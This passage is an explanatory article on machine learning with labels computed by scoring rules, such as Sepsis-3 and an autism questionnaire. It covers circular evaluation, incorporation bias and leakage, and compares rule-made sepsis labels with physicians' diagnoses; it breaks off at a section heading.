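# Machine learning on labels made by scoring rules

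## What is a rule-made label, and how can it differ from what it stands for?

Supervised machine learning fits a computer program, called the model, to examples that already have an answer, called the label. Sometimes a person looked at each case and recorded what was there, but very often a formula calculated the label from other entries in the same dataset. In a public dataset on autism in toddlers, for example, parents answer ten questions about their child, the answers add up to a score, and every child who scores above 3 gets the label "autism traits". Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, checked all 1,054 records and found no exceptions. A model given the ten answers can therefore predict every child's label correctly by rediscovering the scoring formula, without learning anything about autism that the formula lacks.

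It helps to keep four things apart. The inputs, x, are the information about a case that the model sees: the ten answers, perhaps with the child's age and sex. The phenomenon, z, is the state of the world that the label should record, here whether the child is autistic. The label, y, is the value that the dataset gives as the correct answer. The labeling rule, g, is the procedure that produces it. In symbols,

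y = g(x_R),

where x_R is the part of the inputs that the rule itself uses. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, call such inputs defining features. For the toddlers the ten answers are the defining features, and g is a sum with a cut-off; age and sex belong to x but play no part in g. A label that comes out of a rule in this way, and not from an independent observation of the phenomenon, is a rule-made label.

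The equation does not include z, whether the child is autistic. The questionnaire's designers hoped that the label y would follow z closely, and it may. But two children with identical answers get the same label even if only one of them is autistic.

### Measuring a model against its labels

Developers usually split a dataset in two. They train the model on one part and test it on the other, so that it can't score well just by memorizing its examples. The simplest measure of performance is accuracy, the share of test cases in which the model's answer equals the label. A program can have fairly high accuracy without distinguishing positive cases from negative ones. Of the toddlers, 728 have the positive label and 326 the negative one, so a program that always answers "yes" is 69% accurate. Developers can detect this problem with two other measures. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases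 that the model marks as positive, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it marks as negative. The program that always answers "yes" has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

Many models output a number instead of a yes or no, and the user chooses the cut-off. Raising the cut-off generally increases specificity and lowers sensitivity. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the model without fixing a cut-off. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The toddler data contain 728 × 326, or 237,328, pairs of one positive and one negative child, and the AUC is the share of those pairs that the model orders correctly, with ties counting half.

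All of these measures compare the model with y, so they can miss errors in y itself. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 children have some condition, and that a rule marks 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 who do not have it. A model that copies the rule exactly will score 100% on accuracy, sensitivity and specificity when tested against the rule's labels. Measured against the condition itself, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 90%, and more than half of the children it marks (90 of 170) do not have the condition. Testing on held-out data does not reveal these errors, because the same rule labeled both the training and test data. This is circular evaluation, which means testing a model against labels that share their source with its inputs or its training labels. Measuring how well the model detects the condition requires an independent reference label, meaning a judgment or measurement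 of the phenomenon that does not use the rule.

### Where the rules come from

Some rules are consensus criteria, which are definitions of a disease agreed on by a panel of specialists. The current definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, requires an infection together with organ failure, which in practice means at least two points on SOFA, a scale that uses fixed thresholds to turn laboratory values and other measurements into points. Such definitions change over time. In *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*, Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018) describe them as working models of a disease and give the example of acute kidney injury, which has two recent definitions, RIFLE and KDIGO. If a dataset switched from one to the other, some of its labels could change even though the patients had not. They conclude that good performance on such labels is only as good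 as the underlying criteria.

Checklists are a second large source. The autism questionnaire is one, and Ben Ammar and Karamti also name the PHQ-9 for depression, the GAD-7 for anxiety, and risk scores such as MELD, which doctors use in liver disease. Labels also come from earlier automated systems. A wearable device may apply fixed cut-offs to its readings and record that the wearer was asleep. A later model may train on that record as if somebody had watched the person sleep.

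Rule-made labels are quick to produce and consistent. Hagmann and colleagues worked with about 404,000 measurement points from 620 intensive-care patients, which a rule can label in one pass but a team of physicians could hardly label at all. Independent measurements also take time that people may not want to give. Experts can also disagree with each other. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026), a review of models for detecting inflammation around the roots of teeth, cites a comparison in which two specialists read the same 1,717 X-rays and disagreed on 22% of the teeth. A rule would have labeled the same X-ray the same way every time, including any mistakes.

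Making a usable rule takes work, and the people who do it seldom expect perfection. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they decide what a model should predict. One needed labels for animal diseases. Human medicine has a mature coding scheme for diagnoses, but the definitions of animal diseases were vague, and clinicians had trouble specifying what should count as diabetes in a dog. So the data scientist and a vet read clinical notes to find animals that the current definition misclassified, and the data scientist then revised the definition to catch them, for instance by adding a condition on white blood cell count. After 20 to 30 rounds, the definition covered the major dimensions of the disease, and the data scientist was content to leave 10% of the animals mislabeled.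 A model that later matched those labels perfectly would also be wrong about that 10%.

Another participant wanted to predict complications of diabetes, found heart disease hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function. The inputs included kidney markers closely related to the new outcome's definition, so it was unclear whether the model had found real signal. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have given it more weight in a clinical tool. Guerdan and colleagues found a similar imbalance in other interviews, where participants often compromised on validity while several held to a fixed minimum for predictive performance, in one case an AUC of 0.7. An outcome closely related to the inputs can easily meet such a minimum, so this habit probably favors labels whose defining features are in the data. The interviews cannot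 show how common the habit is, because they covered only fifteen people from the researchers' own professional networks.

### Random errors, shortcuts and leakage

Rule-made labels are easy to confuse with other faults in data, such as random label error. A rule gives the same label whenever a particular set of answers comes up, whether that label is right or wrong, so its errors follow the defining features in a pattern that a model can learn. If a clerk mistypes one diagnosis in twenty at random, by contrast, the mistakes are unrelated to the patients' inputs, and no model can learn to predict them.

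A shortcut is an input that correlates with the label because of an accident in how the data were collected. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine, the traces that machine leaves on the image will correlate with the disease at that hospital. If the hospital switches machines, the traces disappear but the label stays the same. When a defining feature changes enough, however, the rule returns a different label. Hagmann and colleagues offer a statistical test that separates defining features from inputs that are merely strong predictors.

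Leakage ordinarily means giving a model information that it should not have when it makes its prediction. Ghassemi and colleagues imagine a model that predicts deaths in hospital from records up to the time of death. It can learn that a patient whose ventilator was switched off in the last hour will die. This is accurate but has no clinical use, since staff often switch the machine off after the family has decided to end treatment. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* concerns a more ordinary case, in which models predict the outcome of a hospital stay from diagnostic codes that the hospital finalizes only after discharge. Ten questionnaire answers are different, because parents give them before anyone computes the label, and a clinic could collect them for any new child.

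Researchers disagree about whether defining features count as leakage. Hagmann and colleagues think they don't. They argue that it is legitimate to diagnose an illness by its consensus definition and to use the measurements involved as model inputs. The problem, in their view, is using those measurements twice, directly as inputs and indirectly through the labels. Ben Ammar and Karamti, by contrast, call a rule-generated label a clear instance of leakage. They cite the taxonomy in Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), a survey that found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields.

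The taxonomy gives them weaker support than that. Its closest category covers features that a model cannot legitimately use, such as blood-pressure drugs as an input for predicting high blood pressure, and Kapoor and Narayanan leave the judgment of legitimacy to people who know the subject. They do not mention rule-made labels there, and they put outcomes that are poor proxies for the phenomenon under a separate heading, data quality. Other definitions of leakage disagree. *Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring Using Thermoelectric Energy Harvesting*, an engineering paper whose labels come from rules about the state of a valve, explicitly counts any feature that encodes the labeling rule as leakage. In *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for appraising medical prediction models, Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) use the word only for development data that slip into the evaluation, a definition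 under which the toddler questionnaire involves no leakage.

The disagreement is partly about terms, but the choice of term affects the remedy. Someone who sees leakage will want to delete the inputs, while someone who sees double use will look for a better label. For sepsis, looking for a better label seems wiser, because the laboratory values will be available when the model runs and any doctor would want to use them. Clinical researchers face a similar dilemma when they evaluate tests. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the protocol of a trial comparing two kinds of scan, relies on a panel of experts to decide who has the disease. If the panel sees the scans, the scans may appear more accurate than they are; if it doesn't, it may get the diagnosis wrong.

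### Older names for the problem

Diagnostic researchers call this incorporation bias. They compare the test under study, called the index test, with a reference test that stands in for the truth. The bias arises when the index test's result helps determine the reference result. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* illustrates this with a study of whether a hand X-ray can predict which finger fractures will need surgery. The surgeons look at that same X-ray when they decide whether to operate, so the prediction will appear better than it is. In the three police studies the paper appraises, one sobriety test served as both the index test and the reference test for impairment. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, incorporation bias usually overstates both sensitivity and specificity. It is not rare.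 *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of a blood test for infection in newborns, found that in 10 of 18 studies a rival test used for comparison was also part of the reference standard.

The term "incorporation bias" fits rule-made labels closely but not exactly. Alkhattab and Bokhary reserve it for cases in which the output of the test under study enters the reference. They speak of correlated errors on a shared source when a model and a human expert only read the same X-ray, since both will miss a lesion that the image does not show. A model trained on the toddler data falls between these cases, because its output never enters the label but its inputs completely determine it. If the questionnaire itself is treated as the index test, "incorporation bias" applies directly.

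Personnel psychologists have a related term, criterion contamination. They check a selection test against a criterion, which is a measure of success such as a supervisor's rating after a year in the job. The criterion is contaminated when something other than job performance affects it. For example, a supervisor who has seen the test scores may let them influence the ratings, and the test will then seem to predict performance better than it does.

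Both terms rest on the idea of construct validity. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as depression or a pupil's reading ability, and construct validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects it. Alkhattab and Bokhary distinguish construct validity from two other properties of a reference label, its independence from the data under test and its accuracy. The toddler label is not independent of the ten answers, and its accuracy as a sign of autism is unknown until somebody examines the children. Its construct validity depends on what it is claimed to measure. The label is correct by definition as a record of who screens positive on this questionnaire, but the claim that it identifies autistic children needs further evidence.

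Hagmann and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the problem they describe "has not been discussed in the literature so far". The original version of the appraisal tool, *PROBAST* (2019), came out two years before the 2021 book from which their paper grew. Its questions, which *Artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis of ocular trauma* lists in full, include a check for double use: "Were predictors excluded from the outcome definition?" *Prediction models for major adverse cardiovascular events after percutaneous coronary intervention*, a review that applied the tool, reports five studies that broke this rule, for instance by counting heart failure among the outcomes while using a blood marker of heart failure as a predictor. Moons and colleagues kept the idea in their revision, where reviewers check whether the outcome was assessed "without use or knowledge of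 predictor data". Ghassemi and colleagues came close to describing the problem in 2018, but they treated faulty definitions and leakage as separate hazards. Hagmann and colleagues add that a model given the defining features may learn only the known definition, and then fail on patients for whom one of those measurements is missing.

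## Why does a model trained on such labels learn the rule?

Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. When the inputs include every measurement the labeling rule used, the closest match is the rule itself. This follows from a short calculation that requires few assumptions about the kind of model.

In a hypothetical hospital, 200 of 1,000 patients have some illness. A rule labels the patients from their laboratory values, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 92%. It gives a positive label to 140 of the 200 ill patients and to 64 of the 800 healthy ones. The other 60 ill patients get a negative label, so 124 of the 1,000 labels are wrong.

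### The best prediction of the label

A typical classifier outputs a probability p that the label is positive. During training, an algorithm changes the model's internal numbers to reduce a penalty, the loss, averaged over all the examples. A common choice is the log loss, which equals −ln p when the label is positive and −ln(1 − p) when it is negative. Consider all patients who share the same inputs x, and let q be the fraction of them with a positive label. Their average loss is

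−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q. So the penalty is lowest when the model predicts the fraction of positive labels among patients with those inputs, P(y = 1 | x). Squared error, another common penalty, is also lowest at p = q.

If physicians had examined every patient, q could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because two patients with identical laboratory values may have different diagnoses. A rule gives them the same label. Once x contains every defining feature, q has to be 0 or 1, and

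P(y = 1 | x) = g(x_R).

The illness, z, no longer appears. In the example, 140 of the 204 patients with a positive label are ill, as are 60 of the 796 with a negative one, so the best estimates of the risk of illness from the rule's verdict alone are 0.69 and 0.075. Scored against the labels, those estimates give an average log loss of about 0.14 per patient, while predictions of 1 and 0 give zero loss. Training therefore pushes the model away from sound estimates of the illness and toward certainty about the label.

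More data and larger models make the copy more accurate. With few examples, a model may put a cut-off in slightly the wrong place, and a simple model may be unable to express a complicated rule at all. For example, the kidney part of SOFA is the larger of two stepped scores, and Hagmann and colleagues fitted it to 95% with a model that could only add up separate curves. A bigger network could close that gap, but only by moving closer to g. It would not correct the 124 wrong labels, because they are not random errors that a model could average out.

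### Why the other inputs add nothing

Suppose the hospital also records a new blood marker that detects the illness much better than the rule does. Once the model has the defining features, the label is already settled, so

P(y = 1 | x_R, marker) = P(y = 1 | x_R).

The marker could help a doctor see that many of the 64 people falsely flagged are healthy. A model that used the marker this way would have a higher training loss, because all 64 are labeled positive.

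Hagmann and colleagues prove a formal version of this for generalized additive models, which predict by adding up one curve per input. If such a model can express the rule, then as the number of examples grows, the curve for every input outside the rule converges to a flat line at zero. The proof covers splines, a standard type of curve, and nobody had shown the same for versions built from neural networks. The calculation with the loss does apply to neural networks, but it concerns only their predictions, not how they compute them. If another input duplicates a defining feature throughout the training data, a network can use either one with the same training loss.

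The effect also appears outside medicine. In *False perfection in machine prediction*, Hagmann and Riezler (2021) studied software that searches for older patents relevant to a new application. Their dataset graded relevance by a citation rule: 3 if both patents belonged to the same family (one invention patented in several countries), 2 if a patent examiner had cited the older one, 1 if the inventor had, and 0 otherwise. Two measures of text similarity accounted for 62% of the variation in these grades. When the researchers added the three kinds of citation as inputs, the fit rose to 100% and the curves for text similarity went flat. Text similarity was still as informative as before about whether one patent matters to another, but it added nothing to the prediction once the model had the inputs that determined the grades.

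### How the benchmark ranks a better model lower

Suppose a second team at the hospital builds a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% for the illness itself. It correctly classifies 180 of the ill patients and 760 of the healthy ones, or 940 in all. A copy of the rule correctly classifies 140 of the ill patients and 736 of the healthy ones, or 876 in all.

The benchmark, however, measures agreement with the labels. If the better model's errors are independent of the rule's among patients with the same true condition, both are right for 63% of the ill (0.90 × 0.70) and both are wrong for 3% (0.10 × 0.30), so they agree on 66%, or 132 patients. Among the healthy, they agree on 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 87.8%, or about 702 patients.

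| Model | Right about the illness | Agrees with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the rule | 876 | 1,000 |
| Better model | 940 | about 834 |
| Perfect diagnosis | 1,000 | 876 |

The better model scores about 17 percentage points lower than the copy. Its measured sensitivity is 63% instead of 90%, because it rejects most of the rule's false alarms and the benchmark counts each rejection as a missed case. The independence assumption affects the size of the gap but not the ranking. The better model would agree with 936 labels if all 60 of its errors were on patients the rule also misclassifies, and with 816 if none were.

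Kidney researchers face the same problem when they evaluate medical tests. Doctors usually diagnose acute kidney injury from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and researchers score newer markers of kidney damage against that criterion. *Biomarkers for early diagnosis of AKI in the ICU* calls the comparison questionable because creatinine is a poor marker of kidney function. If a new marker is high while creatinine is normal, researchers using this criterion count the result as an error, whether the marker gave a false alarm or detected an injury that creatinine missed.

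### When some defining features are missing

Many datasets contain only some of the measurements the rule used. The best prediction is then the probability that the rule would give a positive label, given the available inputs. This probability is usually strictly between 0 and 1. Inputs the rule didn't use also become useful, because they help predict the missing measurements.

On the patent data, a network can nearly reproduce the rule's labels from only some of the rule's inputs. Hagmann and Riezler trained neural networks on a simplified label that counted an older patent as relevant if it had any of the three kinds of citation. They scored the networks by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct and runs from 0 to 100%. Without citation inputs, the network reached 76%. Adding inventor citations raised this to 83%, and adding examiner citations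 as well raised it to nearly 100%, even though the network still had no information about patent families.

Deleting the obvious inputs may therefore leave much of the information the rule uses. Under Sepsis-3, researchers commonly infer a suspected infection from orders for both antibiotics and blood cultures. Removing the infection variable but keeping the medication list leaves the antibiotic orders, one of those two signs, in the data. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives antibiotics for sepsis as an example of treatment data that leak the label into training.

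*Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring* uses temperature and ultrasound readings to sort steam traps, valves that drain water from steam pipes, into six categories by their condition. Its best model's average F1 across the categories fell from 0.88 with 108 inputs to 0.50 when a stricter exclusion left 81. This drop could have occurred because the model had been reconstructing the labeling rule, or because the deleted inputs were simply good evidence about the valves. The project's records no longer contain the exact numerical rules, so nobody can check which inputs they used. Two of the six categories were also missing from the test data.

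A model is still trained to predict the rule's output even when the features that define the label are removed from its inputs. It may identify the illness more accurately than its labels do if the remaining inputs track the illness more closely than they track the rule's measurements. If those inputs are mostly substitutes for the measurements, the model will reproduce the rule's mistakes, though less exactly.

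### Forecasting a later label

Forecasting seems to keep a model from learning the rule, because the model does not receive the measurements that will determine the future label. *Early Prediction of Causes (not Effects) in Healthcare* (Staniek, Fracarolli and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual setup in hospital data. The model receives several hours of measurements, up to time t, and predicts the label that a consensus definition will assign to later measurements, g(x_R at time t + h).

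Many bodily measurements change slowly. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 patients will have the same label tomorrow as today. A model can then predict tomorrow's labels with 95% accuracy by applying the scoring rule to today's values, without learning anything about how the illness develops.

Gaps in the data can make this worse. Hospitals don't repeat every blood test every day, and developers often fill a gap with the last recorded value. If nobody repeats a test before tomorrow and developers copy today's result forward, the rule computes tomorrow's label from today's result. The forecast for that patient is then a calculation from known inputs, so the best prediction is again exactly 0 or 1. Hagmann and colleagues expected both effects to bring defining features back into forecasting, although their experiments used only current labels.

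Carried-forward values are common in both model inputs and the data used to compute labels. *Continuous and early prediction of future moderate and severe Acute Kidney Injury* describes a model that needs hourly data and carries old values forward for up to four days. Carried-forward inputs do little harm on their own, but the model learns the rule when the label is also computed from a carried-forward value. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024) fills gaps in the data before applying clinical definitions to create labels. However, it leaves a time step unlabeled if the data confirm neither failure nor stability in the period ahead, which should remove some of the cases with the fewest measurements.

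The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial program that warns anesthetists of low blood pressure during surgery, is the clearest example of a forecast that mostly restates the present. It uses the pressure wave in the patient's artery to predict when mean arterial pressure will fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Michard, Mulder and colleagues (2025), in *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, report a correlation of 0.99 between the index and the current pressure in a study of 100 patients. In several studies the index predicted low pressure no better than the current pressure did, at any cut-off. Slow change explains only part of this. Michard and colleagues mainly blame the way the developers selected their training data, which made current pressure look like an unusually good predictor.

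Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, compared the index with an ordinary pressure alarm in 91 patients who had 448 episodes of low pressure. An alarm set at 72 mmHg gave the same amount of warning as the index's immediate alert. Low pressure followed 27% of the alarms and 31% of the alerts. When the researchers counted only alerts that lasted 40 seconds, the index seemed much better, with low pressure following 56% of them. The difference disappeared when they also required the alarm to last 40 seconds.

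Forecasts do not always reduce to the rule in this way. In *A simple real-time model for predicting acute kidney injury in hospitalized patients*, Simonov, Ugwuowo and colleagues (2019) predicted whether a patient's creatinine would rise enough within 24 hours to meet the KDIGO definition. The recent change in creatinine was by far the strongest predictor in their full model, which had an average AUC of 0.73, but on its own it had an AUC of only about 0.6. Two design choices probably explain the low AUC of recent change alone. The researchers dropped all records from after the injury began, so the model could not raise its score by recognizing patients who already met the definition. They also carried old values forward, and the recorded change in creatinine was zero at most time points, so it gave little basis for ranking patients.

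Staniek and colleagues propose forecasting the measurements first, then applying the definition to the forecasts as a separate, visible step. A doctor can then see which predicted value led to the warning, and a hospital that prefers another definition can apply it without retraining the model. However, this does not make the definition more accurate. In the 1,000-patient example, a perfect forecast of the laboratory values would still lead to 124 wrong diagnoses.

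### Why a held-out test does not show the problem

A held-out test can expose a model that has memorized its training examples, because the chance details of those examples do not recur in new records. But a model that has learned g will make no errors in training or on the test set, because the same rule labels both, so the test will miss the problem. A test on next year's patients has the same weakness if the same rule labels them.

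Simonov and colleagues tested their model at two more hospitals and found AUCs of 0.69 and 0.76, close to the 0.74 at the first. This is good evidence that the model can predict a creatinine rise elsewhere, but all three hospitals used the creatinine criterion, so the comparison cannot reveal injuries that creatinine misses. The researchers also checked two outcomes that the criterion does not define. The full model's average AUC was 0.82 for dialysis and 0.72 for death. The change in creatinine alone had some value for predicting the label but predicted dialysis no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.51. The dialysis figures are less certain than the rest because fewer than 1% of patients needed dialysis.

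The problem can appear suddenly when a model is used on data that lacks the defining features. Hagmann and Riezler took the patent network that had scored 100% and set all its citation inputs to zero in the test data. Its F1 fell to 0%. In a sense the network was still working correctly, since the rule labels a pair of patents with no citations irrelevant, and the inputs now showed no citations for any pair. A network trained without citations reached 76% on the same test patents, so the texts did contain useful information, which the first network had not needed to learn.

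Accuracy can hide this kind of failure. Suppose the invented hospital stops measuring the laboratory values that the rule uses, and its software fills the gaps with normal ones. The model that copied the rule will then mark nobody. It will miss every patient who is ill but still be right about 800 of the 1,000 patients, down from 876. Discharge codes are never available when a model is in use, yet *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* mentions a code for brain death among the inputs to models that predict death in hospital.

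### When the rule is the right thing to learn

Sometimes the user wants the rule's output itself. The respiratory part of SOFA requires an oxygen measurement from arterial blood, and ward staff might want an estimate of the score before anyone draws the sample. Agreement with the rule is then the right measure of a model that predicts the score from a finger sensor.

If all the defining features are available and the rule is fixed, a model is usually unnecessary. Hagmann and Riezler point out that a program could apply the thresholds directly. Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, accept this but teach rules to language models because they want a model that writes out each step and can learn exceptions from a physician's corrections. For example, a physician might point out that a chronic condition should change a patient's score. They had no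 real corrections, so they simulated them.

Staniek and colleagues trained a small language model on 15,000 worked examples, after which it computed the total SOFA score for a patient's first day correctly in 98% of cases. Before training, when prompted with the definition and one example, it was correct in 11%. The best of the other models they prompted this way reached 44%, though privacy terms on the data ruled out the larger commercial systems. When the trained model had to forecast the next day's measurements before applying the same rule, it got the total score right in only 20% of cases, or 24% with the help of a specialized forecasting model. The researchers conclude that forecasting is the bottleneck, since the model can apply the rule almost perfectly once it has the numbers.

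## What happened when diagnoses were labeled by medical criteria and questionnaires?

Researchers have studied rule-made labels more closely in sepsis than in most diseases. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. At the University Medical Centre Mannheim, in Germany, researchers have two kinds of label for patients of one surgical intensive care unit. A program computed one kind from a consensus definition, and senior physicians recorded the other at the bedside. Comparing the two shows how far the definition departs from clinical judgment. The public autism data contain no diagnoses, so researchers cannot make this comparison with them.

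### How the sepsis rule works

SOFA, short for Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems: lungs, circulation, liver, blood clotting, kidneys and nervous system. A patient's total therefore runs from 0 to 24. The liver score depends on a single measurement, the concentration of bilirubin, a yellow pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails to clear it. Hagmann and colleagues give these thresholds:

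| Bilirubin (mg/dl) | Liver score |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.2 | 0 |
| Above 1.2, up to 1.9 | 1 |
| Above 1.9, up to 5.9 | 2 |
| Above 5.9, up to 11.9 | 3 |
| Above 11.9 | 4 |

Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score. Many studies assume that a patient with no known earlier organ trouble started from zero, so a total of 2 is enough. An infection usually counts as suspected if a doctor orders antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) close together. The program then checks the SOFA score from 48 hours before the infection was suspected to 24 hours after.

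Hagmann and colleagues cite a 2021 overview by Moor and colleagues of 22 machine-learning studies on predicting sepsis. All but one took their labels from consensus rules such as Sepsis-3, and the models received the measurements those rules use as inputs.

In intensive care, the organ criterion excludes almost nobody. *Impact of different consensus definition criteria on sepsis diagnosis* (Centner, Schoettler and colleagues, 2020) examined 791 patients from the Mannheim unit. Doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture, the usual test for suspected infection, for 369 patients, and 366 of those had a SOFA total of at least 2. So did 370 of the 422 patients without a suspected infection. The sepsis label therefore depended almost entirely on what doctors had ordered. Requiring a rise of 2 points instead of a total of 2 made the criterion stricter, but 58% of the patients without a suspected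 infection still met it.

A model trained on Sepsis-3 labels in such a unit therefore learns mainly to predict doctors' orders. If its inputs include measurements taken after a doctor has acted, it can score well by recognizing patients who are already receiving treatment.

### A network that learned the liver score

Hagmann and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the liver score from 43 inputs, including bilirubin, for 620 Mannheim patients. It was 99.7% accurate on the training data and 97% accurate on the test data. When they replaced every bilirubin reading in the test data with the average value, accuracy fell to 76.3%, and the network predicted 0 in 99.7% of cases. Roughly 76% of the test labels were 0, so always predicting 0 would have been about as accurate.

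The network clearly depended on bilirubin, but it is less clear that the other inputs offered a good alternative. A second network, trained without bilirubin from the start, also had a test accuracy of 76%. In the patent experiment, by contrast, a network trained without citations did far better than one trained with citations but tested without them. Without bilirubin, neither liver network was more accurate than always giving the same answer, so the other 42 inputs may contain too little information to estimate the score well.

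However, the two networks may differ in a way that accuracy doesn't show. The second network's answers varied with several other measurements, so it may have identified some damaged livers but also classified healthy ones as damaged. Sensitivity to scores above 0 would show this better.

The failure would matter in practice even if no better model were possible. If a bilirubin test were skipped and an average value filled in, the first network would rate nearly every patient's liver as healthy, including those of patients in liver failure. Giving no answer would be safer, because it would prompt someone to order the test.

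### The physicians' questionnaire

The Mannheim researchers collected labels that did not come from a formula by surveying senior physicians. *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* (Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues, 2022) describes the ten-item form that the physicians filled in on a tablet at 2 p.m. each day for every patient in the unit, for 355 days from July 2016. In the central item, they chose a working diagnosis from five options: neither SIRS nor sepsis, SIRS, sepsis, severe sepsis, or septic shock. SIRS, or systemic inflammatory response syndrome, means at least two of four signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse, with or without an infection. Before Sepsis-3, the consensus definition of sepsis was SIRS caused by an infection. The researchers gave no instructions on how to choose a diagnosis, because they wanted the physicians'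 own opinions.

The physicians completed 7,291 forms. These covered 761 stays that began and ended within the survey period, which the researchers used to test the consensus definitions. They left out 23 stays with missing diagnoses or an unclear start of sepsis. The table shows how well the older SIRS-based rule and Sepsis-3 matched the physicians' diagnoses. Each range covers both rules, counted with and without the mildest category of sepsis.

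| What the rule had to detect | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis at any time during the stay | 67–73% | 90–94% |
| Onset of sepsis | 53–57% | 82–86% |
| Onset, patients who arrived with sepsis | 59–66% | 89–91% |
| Onset, patients who developed sepsis in the unit | 29–38% | 85–89% |

Over a whole stay, the rules had a sensitivity of about 70% and a specificity of about 92%. For the onset of sepsis, the figures fell to about 55% and 83%. The rules did worst on patients who became septic in the unit, the group an early-warning system is meant to help, and detected only about a third of those cases in time. A model that copied either rule perfectly, including its timing, would also fail to detect the rest in time.

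The researchers counted a rule as correct about onset only if it detected sepsis within the 24 hours before the physicians' first diagnosis. They counted detection three days earlier as an error, even though the rule might have been right and the physicians slow. This could account for some of the disagreement, but Lindner and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity mainly to cases that the rules caught late or missed.

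Many of the missed cases were missed because the computer search found no suspected infection. This happened in 16.6% of the stays with a physician's diagnosis of sepsis, whatever the organ scores were. The two rules also flagged almost the same stays, as one would expect when both start from the same orders and neither organ failure nor SIRS is rare in the unit.

Sepsis-3 defines sepsis as organ failure caused by an abnormal response to infection, but the computed version checks only that organ failure and a suspected infection occur at about the same time. On 157 forms, a physician suspected an infection but chose a diagnosis other than sepsis, and on 153 of those the patient's SOFA score was at least 2. Read literally, Sepsis-3 would classify nearly all of these patients as septic. The physicians may have thought that something else was damaging the organs. Almost half the stays in the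 unit were neurosurgical, and bleeding in the brain can cause widespread inflammation without infection.

### Whether physicians are a better standard

No laboratory test can confirm sepsis, so the physicians' opinions could also be wrong. But physicians have information that the rule lacks, because they examine the patient, talk to colleagues and can wait to see how the illness develops. They also agreed closely with each other in a separate check where two physicians rated each of 126 patients. Their agreement on the working diagnosis was 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

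The physicians also distinguished between patients with similar scores. The average peak SOFA score was 7.9 in stays where SIRS was the worst diagnosis and 7.7 where ordinary sepsis was. Yet patients were on antibiotics on 22.5% of the days with a SIRS diagnosis and 70.9% of those with a sepsis diagnosis. The physicians evidently acted on a distinction that the score does not capture. But this is only weak evidence that the distinction was correct, since the same team made the diagnoses and treated the patients.

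The raters' close agreement has a similar limitation. They worked in one unit and discussed the same patients at shift changes, so they could have made the same mistakes. Five of the six physicians interviewed said the survey had influenced how they evaluated patients. The physicians also saw the laboratory values used in SOFA, and Sepsis-3 had appeared a few months before the survey began. Their judgments are therefore not wholly independent of the rule, although they do not follow mechanically from it.

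Physicians showed only slight agreement on suspected infection. This seems strange, because they agreed on sepsis, which requires an infection. Lindner and colleagues conclude that suspicion of infection is an unclear concept and a poor foundation for a definition.

The wording of the form may also explain the slight agreement on "suspected infection". When physicians diagnosed some form of sepsis, they marked a site of infection 95% of the time but answered yes to "suspected infection" on only 4% to 8% of forms, depending on the severity. Many of them probably took "suspected" to mean "not yet confirmed". If some raters read the question this way and others did not, the slight agreement is poor evidence of how well they recognize an infection. It would still show that "suspected infection" is an unreliable label when its meaning isn't specified.

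The physicians' labels are better for finding errors in Sepsis-3, because that rule did not produce them. They are less suitable for identifying when sepsis begins. A model trained to predict a physician's first diagnosis learns when physicians in Mannheim recognize sepsis, which may be hours after it starts, and a form completed once a day cannot show the hour it started.

Some of the same researchers had already trained models on such labels. In *Leveraging implicit expert knowledge for non-circular machine learning in sepsis prediction*, Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019) report AUCs on par with the state of the art, despite a small dataset. This shows that a model can predict physicians' judgments from patient records, but not that it detects sepsis as well as earlier models did. Those models had to match a different label, and an AUC measured against Sepsis-3 can't be compared directly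 with one measured against a physician's diagnosis.

### Two sepsis rules and nearly identical scores

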